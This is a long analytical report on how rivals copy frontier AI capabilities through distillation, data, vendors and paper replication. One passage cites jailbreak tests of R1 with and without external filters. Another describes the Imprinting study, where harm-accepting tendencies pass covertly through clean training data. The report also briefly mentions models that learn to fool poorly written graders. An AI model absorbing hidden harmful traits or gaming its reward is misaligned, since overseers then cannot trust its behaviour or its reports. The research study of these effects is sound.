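A weaker model turned out to be a better teacher than the strongest one. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 8 points below R1 on GPQA Diamond and 23 points below it on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet students averaged 1.9 points higher when trained on QwQ-32B's code answers instead of R1's, and 2.6 points higher when trained on its mathematics answers. Students trained on answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged roughly 14 or 15 points below those trained on QwQ-32B's. A rival therefore has to run trials to choose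 a teacher and can't rely on a leaderboard.

The choice of questions made a similar difference. Students trained on the best source of coding questions scored 17 points higher on average than those trained on the worst, and two good sources beat a mixture of sixteen by 5 points. Other steps mattered less than many had assumed. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times was about as useful as finding new questions, and discarding answers that looked wrong brought no significant gain. This is discouraging for a developer trying to prevent distillation, since a rival can manage with a fairly small stock of good questions and no reliable way to check the answers.

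Guha and colleagues then combined the best choices and generated 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-weight student scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own student of that size under the same testing conditions, and it averaged 12.4 points more across 12 benchmarks. The two students started from different versions of Qwen, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, knowing how to collect and use outputs seems to add a great deal to what a developer gains from having them. Much of that know-how is now public, including the dataset.

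In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied when distillation beats ordinary training. They trained many pairs of teachers and students and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from the total compute and how the developer divides it between the two. If the developer must first train a teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is usually better. If the teacher already exists, distillation is better, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student.

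A rival that copies another company's model has an advantage because that company has already paid to train the teacher. The rival gains most when it has little compute for the size of model it wants. With plenty of compute, ordinary training could work just as well. The formula's exact thresholds probably don't apply to customers of a closed model, since it describes students that learn from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text.

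*Distillation Scaling Laws* also reports that as the teacher gets better, the student's loss falls at first but rises again past some point. Researchers call this the capacity gap. If this effect were large, a leading developer would get some protection from being far ahead.

Recent work makes that look doubtful. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated an earlier study of the capacity gap in reasoning and added a comparison it had left out, the student's score before distillation. In most cases training on the teacher's mathematics solutions had made the student worse. The students were already tuned to follow instructions and were already good at this kind of mathematics, so the earlier study had mostly been comparing degrees of damage. (Distillation can evidently hurt a competent student, which any rival with a decent model of its own would have to watch for.)

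Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points. Distillation now helped on most of them. Comparing teachers with 14 and 72 billion weights, they found some sign of a capacity gap on eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked. But when one teacher was much better than the other at the task, its students did as well as the other's or better. That advantage came mainly from the better teacher solving more problems, and less from better reasoning in each solution. The test sets were small and most results came from a single run, so the count of eight is uncertain. The general advice to prefer a much stronger teacher seems more reliable.

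The same study is also evidence about how much of the teacher's reasoning the rival needs to see. It compared two teachers with 32 billion weights each, one that wrote short worked solutions and one that wrote long reasoning traces. At the smallest student sizes, the short solutions produced better students on only two of the ten tasks where distillation worked, so even small students could usually learn from long traces.

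That comparison does not directly measure what a rival loses when a developer hides the trace, because the two teachers differed in ability as well as in the length of their solutions, and the short solutions still contained the working. A cleaner test would train three copies of a student on the same teacher's answers to the same questions, giving one copy the full traces, another a summary and the third only the final answers. Guha and colleagues observe that developers began distilling reasoning into small models once Gemini, QwQ and R1 had made long traces visible. This suggests that the traces help but does not show how much.

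### How much compute distillation saves

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) provides the clearest measurement of how much compute distillation can save. Alibaba's Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter student model that had already been trained on text from teacher models and compared two ways of training it further. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many.

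The two methods also seemed to have different effects. The team let the model try each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and measured the share of problems it solved at least once. Reinforcement learning left that share at 90.0%, so it had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Distillation raised the share to 93.3%. This is a difference of only one problem, since AIME 2024 has 30, but the share also rose on AIME 2025, from 83.3% to 86.7%.

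A customer of a closed model couldn't repeat this, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities. The processor hours also leave out those spent on the teacher. Still, a rival that starts with a strong open or stolen model might benefit from someone else's reinforcement learning with a tenth of the usual effort.

Epoch AI weighed messy evidence and guessed that distillation gives a several-fold saving overall. Distilling R1 into Qwen models saved a factor of several in pre-training compute when judged by GPQA Diamond, and a factor of hundreds or more when judged by a standard mathematics benchmark. This spread suggests that the estimated saving depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

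Broader comparisons give smaller numbers. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so distillation can explain at most part of that. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. In blind votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models fall further behind on some benchmarks. These comparisons involve training tokens and model size, which are hard to convert precisely into compute.

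Epoch AI attaches four caveats:

- A student loses ability as it gets smaller, and it would be surprising if a model a hundredth of the teacher's size kept the same broad range of skills.
- Distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than in general use. OpenAI's mini models, for example, are often weak at recalling facts.
- Leading developers could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.
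- Reasoning in many different settings probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning.

A rival could therefore skip only part of a training programme. Even if distillation gave it a good start, it would still need training environments and the engineering to use them.

The outputs are cheap. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 would cost $80,000. If "several-fold" means about five, a rival that was 60 times behind in effective compute, as in the worked comparison of stolen recipes and weights, could train a model as though it were only 12 times behind. It could do this again whenever the leader released a better model, as long as it kept its access. But its own methods would not have improved, so it would return to its old pace if the leader cut off access.

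### What happens to behaviour and safeguards

Safety training shapes a model's answers, so a rival that trains a model on those answers may copy some of the safety training too. In 2023, as Gudibande and colleagues trained their models on more of ChatGPT's conversations, the models wrote less abusive text and began to decline questionable requests in a similar way to ChatGPT. However, those conversations included ChatGPT's refusals, which a rival that collects only mathematics and code would leave out.

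A model trained on another model's outputs does not get a copy of the filters on the original developer's servers, and these filters can block most unsafe responses. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, 85.9% of the responses were unsafe without the company's external risk controls and 4.3% were unsafe with them.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) shows that a rival that copies a teacher model's skills can also copy some of its character. Tang and Yen made two versions of the same Qwen teacher. One tended to accept a risk of harm to people if that helped it reach a goal, and the other tended to avoid the risk. Both answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

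Three smaller models, an older Qwen model and two from other families, were trained on answers from a harm-avoiding or a harm-accepting teacher and tested in the role of a manager who must choose between an objective and people's safety. The Qwen student avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For one of the other students, the figures were 52% and 28%. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the text of the answers. The two teachers favoured different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words. Leaving those positions out of the training shrank the difference between the students by 29% in one case and 59% in the other. Some difference also remained after a third model rewrote the answers.

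The effect also appeared with on-policy distillation, where the students never trained on text from the teacher. Training the students afterwards to prefer the safer of two answers made them more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher were still 7 to 13 points less cautious than those taught by the unmodified one.

This finding has limits. Tang and Yen deliberately gave their teachers opposite tendencies, and the effect was weaker and less regular when they used a Mistral model as the teacher. The effect also didn't extend to refusals, since the students showed no consistent pattern on standard tests of compliance with harmful requests. A rival that distils a careful model might thus get some of its caution in making decisions but not its refusal to help with, say, a weapon, which is more useful for safety. The results also mean a developer can't make data from a badly behaved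 teacher safe just by checking that the answers are correct and harmless.

Distillation may unintentionally weaken some good behaviour. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, argue that a student can match its teacher on ordinary measures of performance and still be less truthful or make worse moral judgements. The training text may contain few examples relevant to either, and a small model may use its limited capacity on more common patterns. They propose a repair that doesn't need the original training data. It uses pairs of better and worse answers while keeping the student close to its previous behaviour. In tests on small students distilled from GPT-2, it improved a measure of moral judgement by 5% to 9% and one of truthfulness by 2% to 5%, with little loss of general performance. These gains are relative to each student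 before the repair, so they don't show how much was lost in distillation. The repair also helps only if a developer chooses to make it.

Students also copy reasoning habits imperfectly. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared R1, DeepSeek's six students and the instruction-tuned versions of the students' base models with people solving the same problems. R1 tended to write longer traces for problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.34 for the students, compared with 0.53 for the comparable models without distillation. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but were worse at reserving longer traces for harder problems.

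Hu and colleagues describe this as superficial mimicry, which is a bit harsh, because the students' average accuracy was 90.0%, up from 85.7% for the undistilled models. The students needed about 2.4 times as much text for each correct answer, which would raise running costs, and they were worse at stopping at the right point. A rival interested in capability would still accept that trade. Hu and colleagues think models learn when to stop through reinforcement learning, but they didn't test whether a round of it would restore that ability in a distilled student.

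A developer can also misjudge its progress if it measures a student model by how closely it resembles the teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) studied a simplified mathematical model in which the teacher couldn't represent part of the real task. As that part grew, the student made larger errors on the real task, but its imitation of the teacher looked equally good. A rival that distils a model therefore needs independent tests, especially for weaknesses the original developer hasn't noticed.

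### From small students to leading models

Most of these students are very small by current standards. DeepSeek's largest has 70 billion weights, OpenThoughts and Imprinting used models of 7 or 8 billion, and Shubham and colleagues used one as small as 120 million. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion. It isn't obvious which way the students' size biases the results. A bigger student can learn more from a strong teacher, so the losses in DeepSeek's table might shrink. But a rival near the frontier already has a good, extensively trained model, which may gain little or even get worse, as the students in Kajitsuka and colleagues' mathematics experiments did.

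The benchmarks are a bigger worry because they test competition mathematics and short programming problems. A program can check the answers, and a single trace contains everything the student needs to imitate. Leading models in 2026 also do long tasks with tools, where each action changes what happens next. A student that departs from the teacher's path after ten steps will face results that the teacher's record doesn't contain. On-policy distillation should help, but a customer of a closed model can't use it in full.

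Researchers can also tune their data to public tests without meaning to. Guha and colleagues guarded against this by removing training questions that resembled the benchmarks and setting four benchmarks aside until the end, and their student still did well on most of them. But after training on more than a million reasoning traces, it scored 10.2% on a set of very hard multiple-choice questions from many fields, slightly below the 12.7% scored by the model it started from.

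Developers do use distillation at much larger scale. Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the 2026 models whose makers used on-policy distillation, often to combine several specialist versions of a model into one. In those cases the teacher belonged to the same developer and was usually no bigger than the student, so the method works on large models when the developer has full access to the teacher. In the reported campaigns against closed models, a large student instead learns only from the text a competitor's model produces, and small-scale experiments are a weak guide to how much it would gain.

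## Experiments on training data, and the vendors that serve several developers

Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is a way to generate training data in bulk. Developers also get data from the web, from paid experts and from companies that build practice tasks, and a rival could obtain data from any of these sources without access to the leader's model. Researchers test how much capability moves with the data alone by changing the dataset while keeping the model and training code the same.

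### Changing only the data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind for language models. Each participant selects text from a shared pool. A standard program then trains a standard model on the selection and tests it on 53 tasks, so any large difference between two models must come from the text. Earlier comparisons of datasets often also changed the architecture or the amount of compute.

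Li and colleagues ran 416 such experiments. Changing details of the program that decides which web pages to keep raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 35% to 44%. The best program was one of the simplest. It was trained on well-chosen examples of good and bad text, and scored each page by its words and word pairs.

A 7-billion-weight model trained on their final dataset scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% and took 6.6 times as much compute to train. This comparison is less controlled than the experiments behind it, because Meta also used a different architecture and training code. Llama 3 8B was also trained on so much text that the last few trillion tokens probably added little. A developer that starts with poorly filtered text would probably cut the compute it needs several-fold, but one that already filters well would gain less.

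Later work has extended the design. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares finished public datasets under one training procedure, instead of different ways of filtering the same pool. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They took 670 million tokens from Li and colleagues' pool and trained models on the raw text and on five filtered versions, the strictest keeping about 2% of the text. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did best on the raw text if they trained for long enough. Large models also learned something from pages whose words were in random order.

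Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole pool could start to beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶, which is 10,000 times less. The estimate extrapolates a long way from small runs, but if it is roughly right, a good filter will be useful for several more years.

### The same test for agents

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied the OpenThoughts approach to agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. In each run, they used SFT to train the same 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 10,000 worked examples, changing only the source of the tasks. The model fixed 32% of the bugs in a test on real software after training on the highest-ranked of 95 sources, and none after training on the lowest-ranked. Training on 100,000 examples from a good mixture of sources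 raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's average score on seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%.

They then ran reinforcement learning eight times, each time with the same starting model and settings. The table gives the average score on three agent benchmarks.

| Source of the practice tasks | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 15.1 |
| Programming-contest problems rewritten as single functions | 21.7 |
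| R2E-Gym (bugs in real code repositories) | 17.4 |
| Coding tasks from a Nemotron collection | 16.2 |
| InferredBugs (bugs in real code repositories) | 15.6 |
| Freelancers' tasks | 15.3 |
| SWE-Smith (bugs inserted into real repositories) | 15.1 |
| Programming-contest environments | 15.1 |
| Instructions to turn into shell commands | 14.1 |

The best and worst sources differed by 7.6 points, while repeats of the same run differed by about 2. Six of the eight sources changed the score by only about a point. The starting model had already learned from worked examples of SWE-Smith tasks, which may be why practising on SWE-Smith added nothing. A rival could easily buy or steal a set of tasks that does not improve its model.

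The rival's model also has to be good enough to start learning. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original Qwen model without first training it on worked examples, its average score rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied which kind of data a developer should get more of. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task, one at a time, and fitted a curve to each:

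error = K × D^(−α) + floor

Here D is the amount of that kind of data, the error is the negative logarithm of the success rate, K is a constant, and the floor is the error that remains however large D gets. In the main setting, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments would therefore remove about 25% of the error above the floor, compared with about 16% for doubling the tasks and about 7% for doubling the attempts.

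The order was the same in all 21 settings tested, although the models had at most 14 billion weights. In two runs with the same compute, dividing the data budget differently changed the success rate by 14 points. Where the two could be separated, most of the benefit of new environments came from unfamiliar apps, websites or code repositories rather than altered versions of the same one. When there were few environments, adding tasks barely improved results. A rival would therefore probably gain more from a few tasks in each of many environments than from every task in one.

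### What a rival could rebuild

"Data" covers at least four assets, and they differ a lot in how hard they are to replace.

Raw public text is the easiest training data for a rival to get without stealing it. Li and colleagues published their pool of 240 trillion tokens (370 terabytes compressed), drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A rival that stole a leader's copy of the public web would save some downloading and cleaning. The copy would stay useful for a long time, though it would contain nothing about later events. Private text is harder to get. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a newsletter essay based partly on visits to Chinese developers, points out that AI teams inside companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from the rest of the business. An independent developer can't recreate that data without the customers.

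The filtering procedure is part of the training recipe. The finished program may be tiny, and the expense is in finding out which version works. Li and colleagues' smallest experiments took 26 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and their largest took 7,300, or about $50 and $15,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. The small experiments predicted the results of the large ones fairly well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 depending on size. A rival could therefore cheaply rebuild a filter as good as the public ones, though it might not match one that a leading developer had refined on much bigger runs. The cost may fall further if AI can do the work. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents choose the data but cannot change the training settings. A stolen filter keeps its value better than most data, because a rival can apply it to each new collection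 of text.

Answers written by experts cost far more. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, which includes simpler work too. A rival could hire similar people, but it would have to pay them and check their work. If it stole a set of expert answers instead, it would avoid that whole cost and could use the answers in any SFT pipeline. Outputs from a strong model are much cheaper, so the stolen answers would lose their advantage once models could write equally good ones. That has probably happened already for school mathematics but may take longer for difficult medical judgements.

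Vendors build training environments, such as imitations of Salesforce and Excel, under contracts worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to The Information, which doubts that these firms have any lasting advantage. A rival with money can therefore rebuild most environments or buy something similar. It can also expand a small supply of environments or questions by generating more. In a study by He and colleagues, artificially generated environments could outnumber real ones by about nine to one before results began to get worse. Raoof and colleagues had only 997 questions from one useful source, an online forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, and rewrote them into more than 21,000 versions. Performance kept improving with the rewritten questions, whereas it had levelled off when they only collected more attempts at the originals.

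The tasks inside an environment go out of date quickest, because a model learns only from tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For a small model that operates a computer through its screen, *ENVS* (2026) chose 86 tasks from a pool of 300 because the model occasionally solved them. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) kept 183 coding tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. Some tasks that were too hard become useful as a model improves, so a copied collection would last longest if its tasks varied widely in difficulty.

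The environment's software and grader can stay useful after the tasks become too easy, because a rival can write harder tasks for the same simulated spreadsheet. The grader may be the most valuable part, because a model trained with a poorly written one learns to get the reward without doing the work.

### Vendors as a channel

A vendor can carry know-how from one developer to another without any theft. It may sell the same environment to both developers, or its staff may use what they learned from one customer when they design something for the next. Developers have to tell vendors quite a lot. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes how some developers build their own environments and ask a vendor for reasoning traces that match a detailed specification. Such a specification shows which skills the developer is working on and what it counts as a good answer. Sixth Tone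 reports that Chinese internet companies move sensitive labelling work to inland provinces instead of offshore because they fear leaks and regard the data as close to a research roadmap.

Meta's 2025 investment in Scale AI drew attention to this overlap because Scale also worked for Meta's competitors. According to press reports at the time, Google planned to leave Scale and OpenAI was winding down its work with the company, though OpenAI said it had started doing so before the deal. Their withdrawal suggests that customers worried about a competitor owning part of their supplier, but it is not evidence that Meta saw their data.

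Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reported that Scale sued Mercor, a competing vendor, that September. The complaint alleged that a former executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. The reported documents concern business strategy, which would do little to improve a developer's model.

In the most serious known incident, in spring 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that many programmers use to connect software to AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes what was known that week. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, along with thousands of other companies. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database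 records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the hackers had also obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By July, Mercor was telling investors it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice its previous one. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. These developers may have concluded that the damage was small, or needed the data too much to leave.

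The breach and Meta's reaction are established, but the theft of customers' training data and any benefit to a rival are not. If the stolen files included such data, the tasks would already be losing value as models improved. Instructions to experts and grading rules could stay useful for longer, because a rival could use them to write new tasks.

Ordinary sales probably transfer more data than breaches do. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure covers many kinds of data service. Some sales include environments, but there is no separate estimate for them. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor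 Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that American policymakers have ignored this trade while restricting chips, and that they could use existing law to stop it. A ban would at least raise Chinese developers' costs, but vendors outside the United States could take some of the business. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, describes the Australian company Appen as already increasingly serving Chinese developers. The amount spent on the data also doesn't show how much capability it added. Measuring that would require comparing the same model trained with and without the data, which the developers are best placed to do.

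### Distilling from people

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, thinks people exaggerate how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Millidge argues that Western developers also distil, but from people. They pay experts through Scale, Surge and Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning, then train models on the results. Chinese developers train on those models' outputs because this is far cheaper and almost as good. If they lost access to the models, they could pay some of the many experts in China instead.

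Millidge also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from RLVR. A rival has to learn to do the hard parts of RLVR itself, which are building varied environments, making graders that the model can't fool, and engineering the training system.

The comparison with human experts fairly describes the training method, since expert and model answers are both used in the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. It is less convincing economically, because a developer that hires experts pays for knowledge its models may lack, while one that copies the resulting model gets part of the benefit at a small fraction of the price.

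The evidence on whether a model needs a starting set of answers varies with the model's size. DeepSeek's large base model learned long reasoning without a teacher's examples, but reinforcement learning alone barely helped Raoof and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model on agent tasks. Millidge's claim is therefore more plausible for developers with large models, who matter most here.

The opposing view is that China lacks a good source of expert data, so its developers must rely on other companies' models. The best evidence for the shortage comes from Interconnected, which reports that China has no full equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor, and that one team tried Chinese vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the effort. Independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore have the strongest reason to distil. However, CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts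 data among China's strengths, and *Global data empires* (Wu et al., 2025) describes labelling centres in smaller Chinese cities, often run jointly by local governments and companies. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because China could have a large workforce for routine labelling and still be short of firms that can manage doctors or senior engineers.

Interconnected argues that demand would solve the lack of a data industry and that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback. It therefore disagrees with Millidge less about the long run than about how much the independent developers would suffer in the meantime. The purchases from American vendors fit parts of both views, since they suggest that domestic suppliers are inadequate but also that Chinese developers have a source of data besides model outputs.

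Researchers could help settle the question by training copies of one large base model on different data, spending the same amount on each. One copy would learn from Chinese experts' answers, another from answers by an American vendor's experts, and a third from a leading closed model's outputs. All would then go through the same reinforcement learning. If they then performed about equally well, the source of the first examples would matter little, as Millidge believes. If the copy trained on model outputs still performed much better, losing access to such outputs would hurt a developer until expert data became cheaper or better.

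An actual loss of access would also help test these views. Millidge would expect little slowdown at any Chinese developer, whereas on Interconnected's account the independent developers would fall behind those inside large technology companies, at least for a while. The result would be hard to interpret unless sales by American vendors and the supply of chips stayed about the same, because a change in either could also slow the independent developers.

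## Replications from papers and public hints

The cheapest way for a rival to learn a competitor's methods is to read about them, but developers rarely publish every detail. When a second team follows a paper and gets a worse result, the shortfall is a rough measure of what the first team left out, such as a setting, a dataset or a fix that its engineers took for granted. The measure is rough because the second team may also have had fewer chips or less skill.

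### Repeating GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, but did not release the weights or the training software. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how other developers caught up, covering GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier estimated each model's compute, cost and team size, and consulted several people who had worked on large language models.

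Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch with an identical architecture and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Few developers tried to replicate a model exactly; most changed something, such as the model's size or main language, probably because a new result attracts more attention than a copy. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper.

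Compute was the biggest obstacle to replication, followed by engineering expertise. Cottier estimates that total spending on compute is about 16 times the cost of salaries for an average project, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. Training text was cheap to collect, and most of the necessary ideas were public. EleutherAI, an independent research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed mainly because it couldn't get enough chips. One of its lead contributors thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill, which Cottier considered optimistic.

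The 23-month delay is weak evidence that the paper was hard to follow, because for most of that time apparently nobody with enough chips and skill was trying to make an exact copy. Once Meta started, its project took 78 days, including 33 days of training. OPT-175B cost about $6 million in compute, counting experiments and failed attempts, compared with about $49 million for GPT-3. Better chips explain much of the difference.

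How much skill a developer had to supply for itself depended on its compute budget. According to Rethink Priorities, a developer with about $10 million to spend on compute needed only about four people with two years' relevant experience between them. With $2 million, it would have needed the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven AI companies, because it could not afford many failed runs. A rich rival could therefore make up for an incomplete recipe by paying for more failed runs.

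A developer can also lose the benefit of keeping a detail secret when a third company publishes something equivalent. OpenAI did not explain the software that divided GPT-3's training among many chips, but Nvidia researchers developed their own and released it as Megatron-LM, which Meta and several other developers built on. Cottier calls this kind of process a "diffusion cascade".

### The value of knowing that something works

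In 2020 Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they were held back by not knowing how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that helped developers most across all the cases, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools.

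OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, had a similar effect in 2024. OpenAI showed what it could do but concealed the key details of its training. Epoch AI notes that several developers released reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1, and slightly beat the full o1 on AIME 2024, 79.8% to 79.2%. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that other athletes soon broke once one had done it.

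A demonstration can save a developer a lot of time. Suppose a developer has ten promising ideas, exactly one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time, it will need 5.5 months on average to find the right one. If it can tell from a competitor's product which idea works, it needs only one month.

The followers' speed may exaggerate the effect, however. Other companies could have been working on reasoning before o1 appeared, just as DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, but even if that is true, the real gap between the two companies was longer.

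A developer can't sell a product while hiding that it works, so its only real protection against replication is delay. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, Cottier thinks another developer would have reached the same point in about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Secrecy of this kind probably delays rivals by months rather than years.

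### The gap in DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek revealed far more about R1 in January 2025 than OpenAI had about o1. Besides releasing the weights, it named its reinforcement learning algorithm, described the rewards and listed the training stages. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports two methods that failed: using a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning, and searching through partial solutions as AlphaGo did to play the board game Go. Developers seldom publish such failures, but knowing about them can help a rival avoid some expensive experiments.

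DeepSeek did not release the training data or many of the settings. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that this left other researchers to work out the best design for the algorithm and the rewards.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

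advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on how far any probability can move in one update.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results with this algorithm. They worked mainly at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and started from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning had brought to 47% on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO gave them 30%. They then added one change after another:

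| Change | Score after adding it (%) | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | Sound but unfinished reasoning earned a penalty |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 | Answers to the same question became almost identical |
| Penalise excess length gradually | 41 | The model needed some pressure to finish in time |
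| Give every token equal weight | 42 | Tokens in long answers counted too little |
| Replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 | Such questions taught the model nothing |

For the second change, Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit on updates from the usual 20% to 28% and left the lower limit alone. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% had no effective limit. The model soon stopped exploring unusual lines of reasoning. Another remedy, used by the K2 Team, is to alternate mathematics with coding.

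The change to token weights corrects a side effect of how plain GRPO averages. It averages over each answer before averaging over the group, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. The model therefore learned too little from good long reasoning, and training barely discouraged long stretches of gibberish.

A model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves, because every reward equals the average and all the advantages are therefore zero. Yu and colleagues kept drawing new questions until each batch contained only questions the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

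The Qwen model started near zero on this test, so the published algorithm alone produced 30 of the 47 points of improvement that DeepSeek had reported (about 64%). The other 17 points are an estimate of what a competent team could not get from the paper. Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical training details and cited several other groups that had similar trouble.

The estimate has weaknesses. DeepSeek trained on mathematics, code and science, whereas Yu and colleagues used only mathematics, so the missing 17 points may reflect different data as well as different settings. DeepSeek may also have solved the same training problems in other ways, or never had some of them. The credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes were added, and the 3-point lead over DeepSeek is only about one of the 30 AIME problems. Still, 17 points is about five problems,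 and Yu and colleagues averaged the results over 32 runs of the test, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The team closed this gap within two months of DeepSeek's report, and its final version needed only half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's score of 47% probably helped, because without it a team that got 30% might have concluded that it had reached the method's limit. ByteDance is a rich company with strong engineers, so a weaker team might have taken much longer. But Yu and colleagues published their code and 17,000 training questions, which made the missing details available to everyone. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on the repaired algorithm.

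### How far other teams reproduced R1

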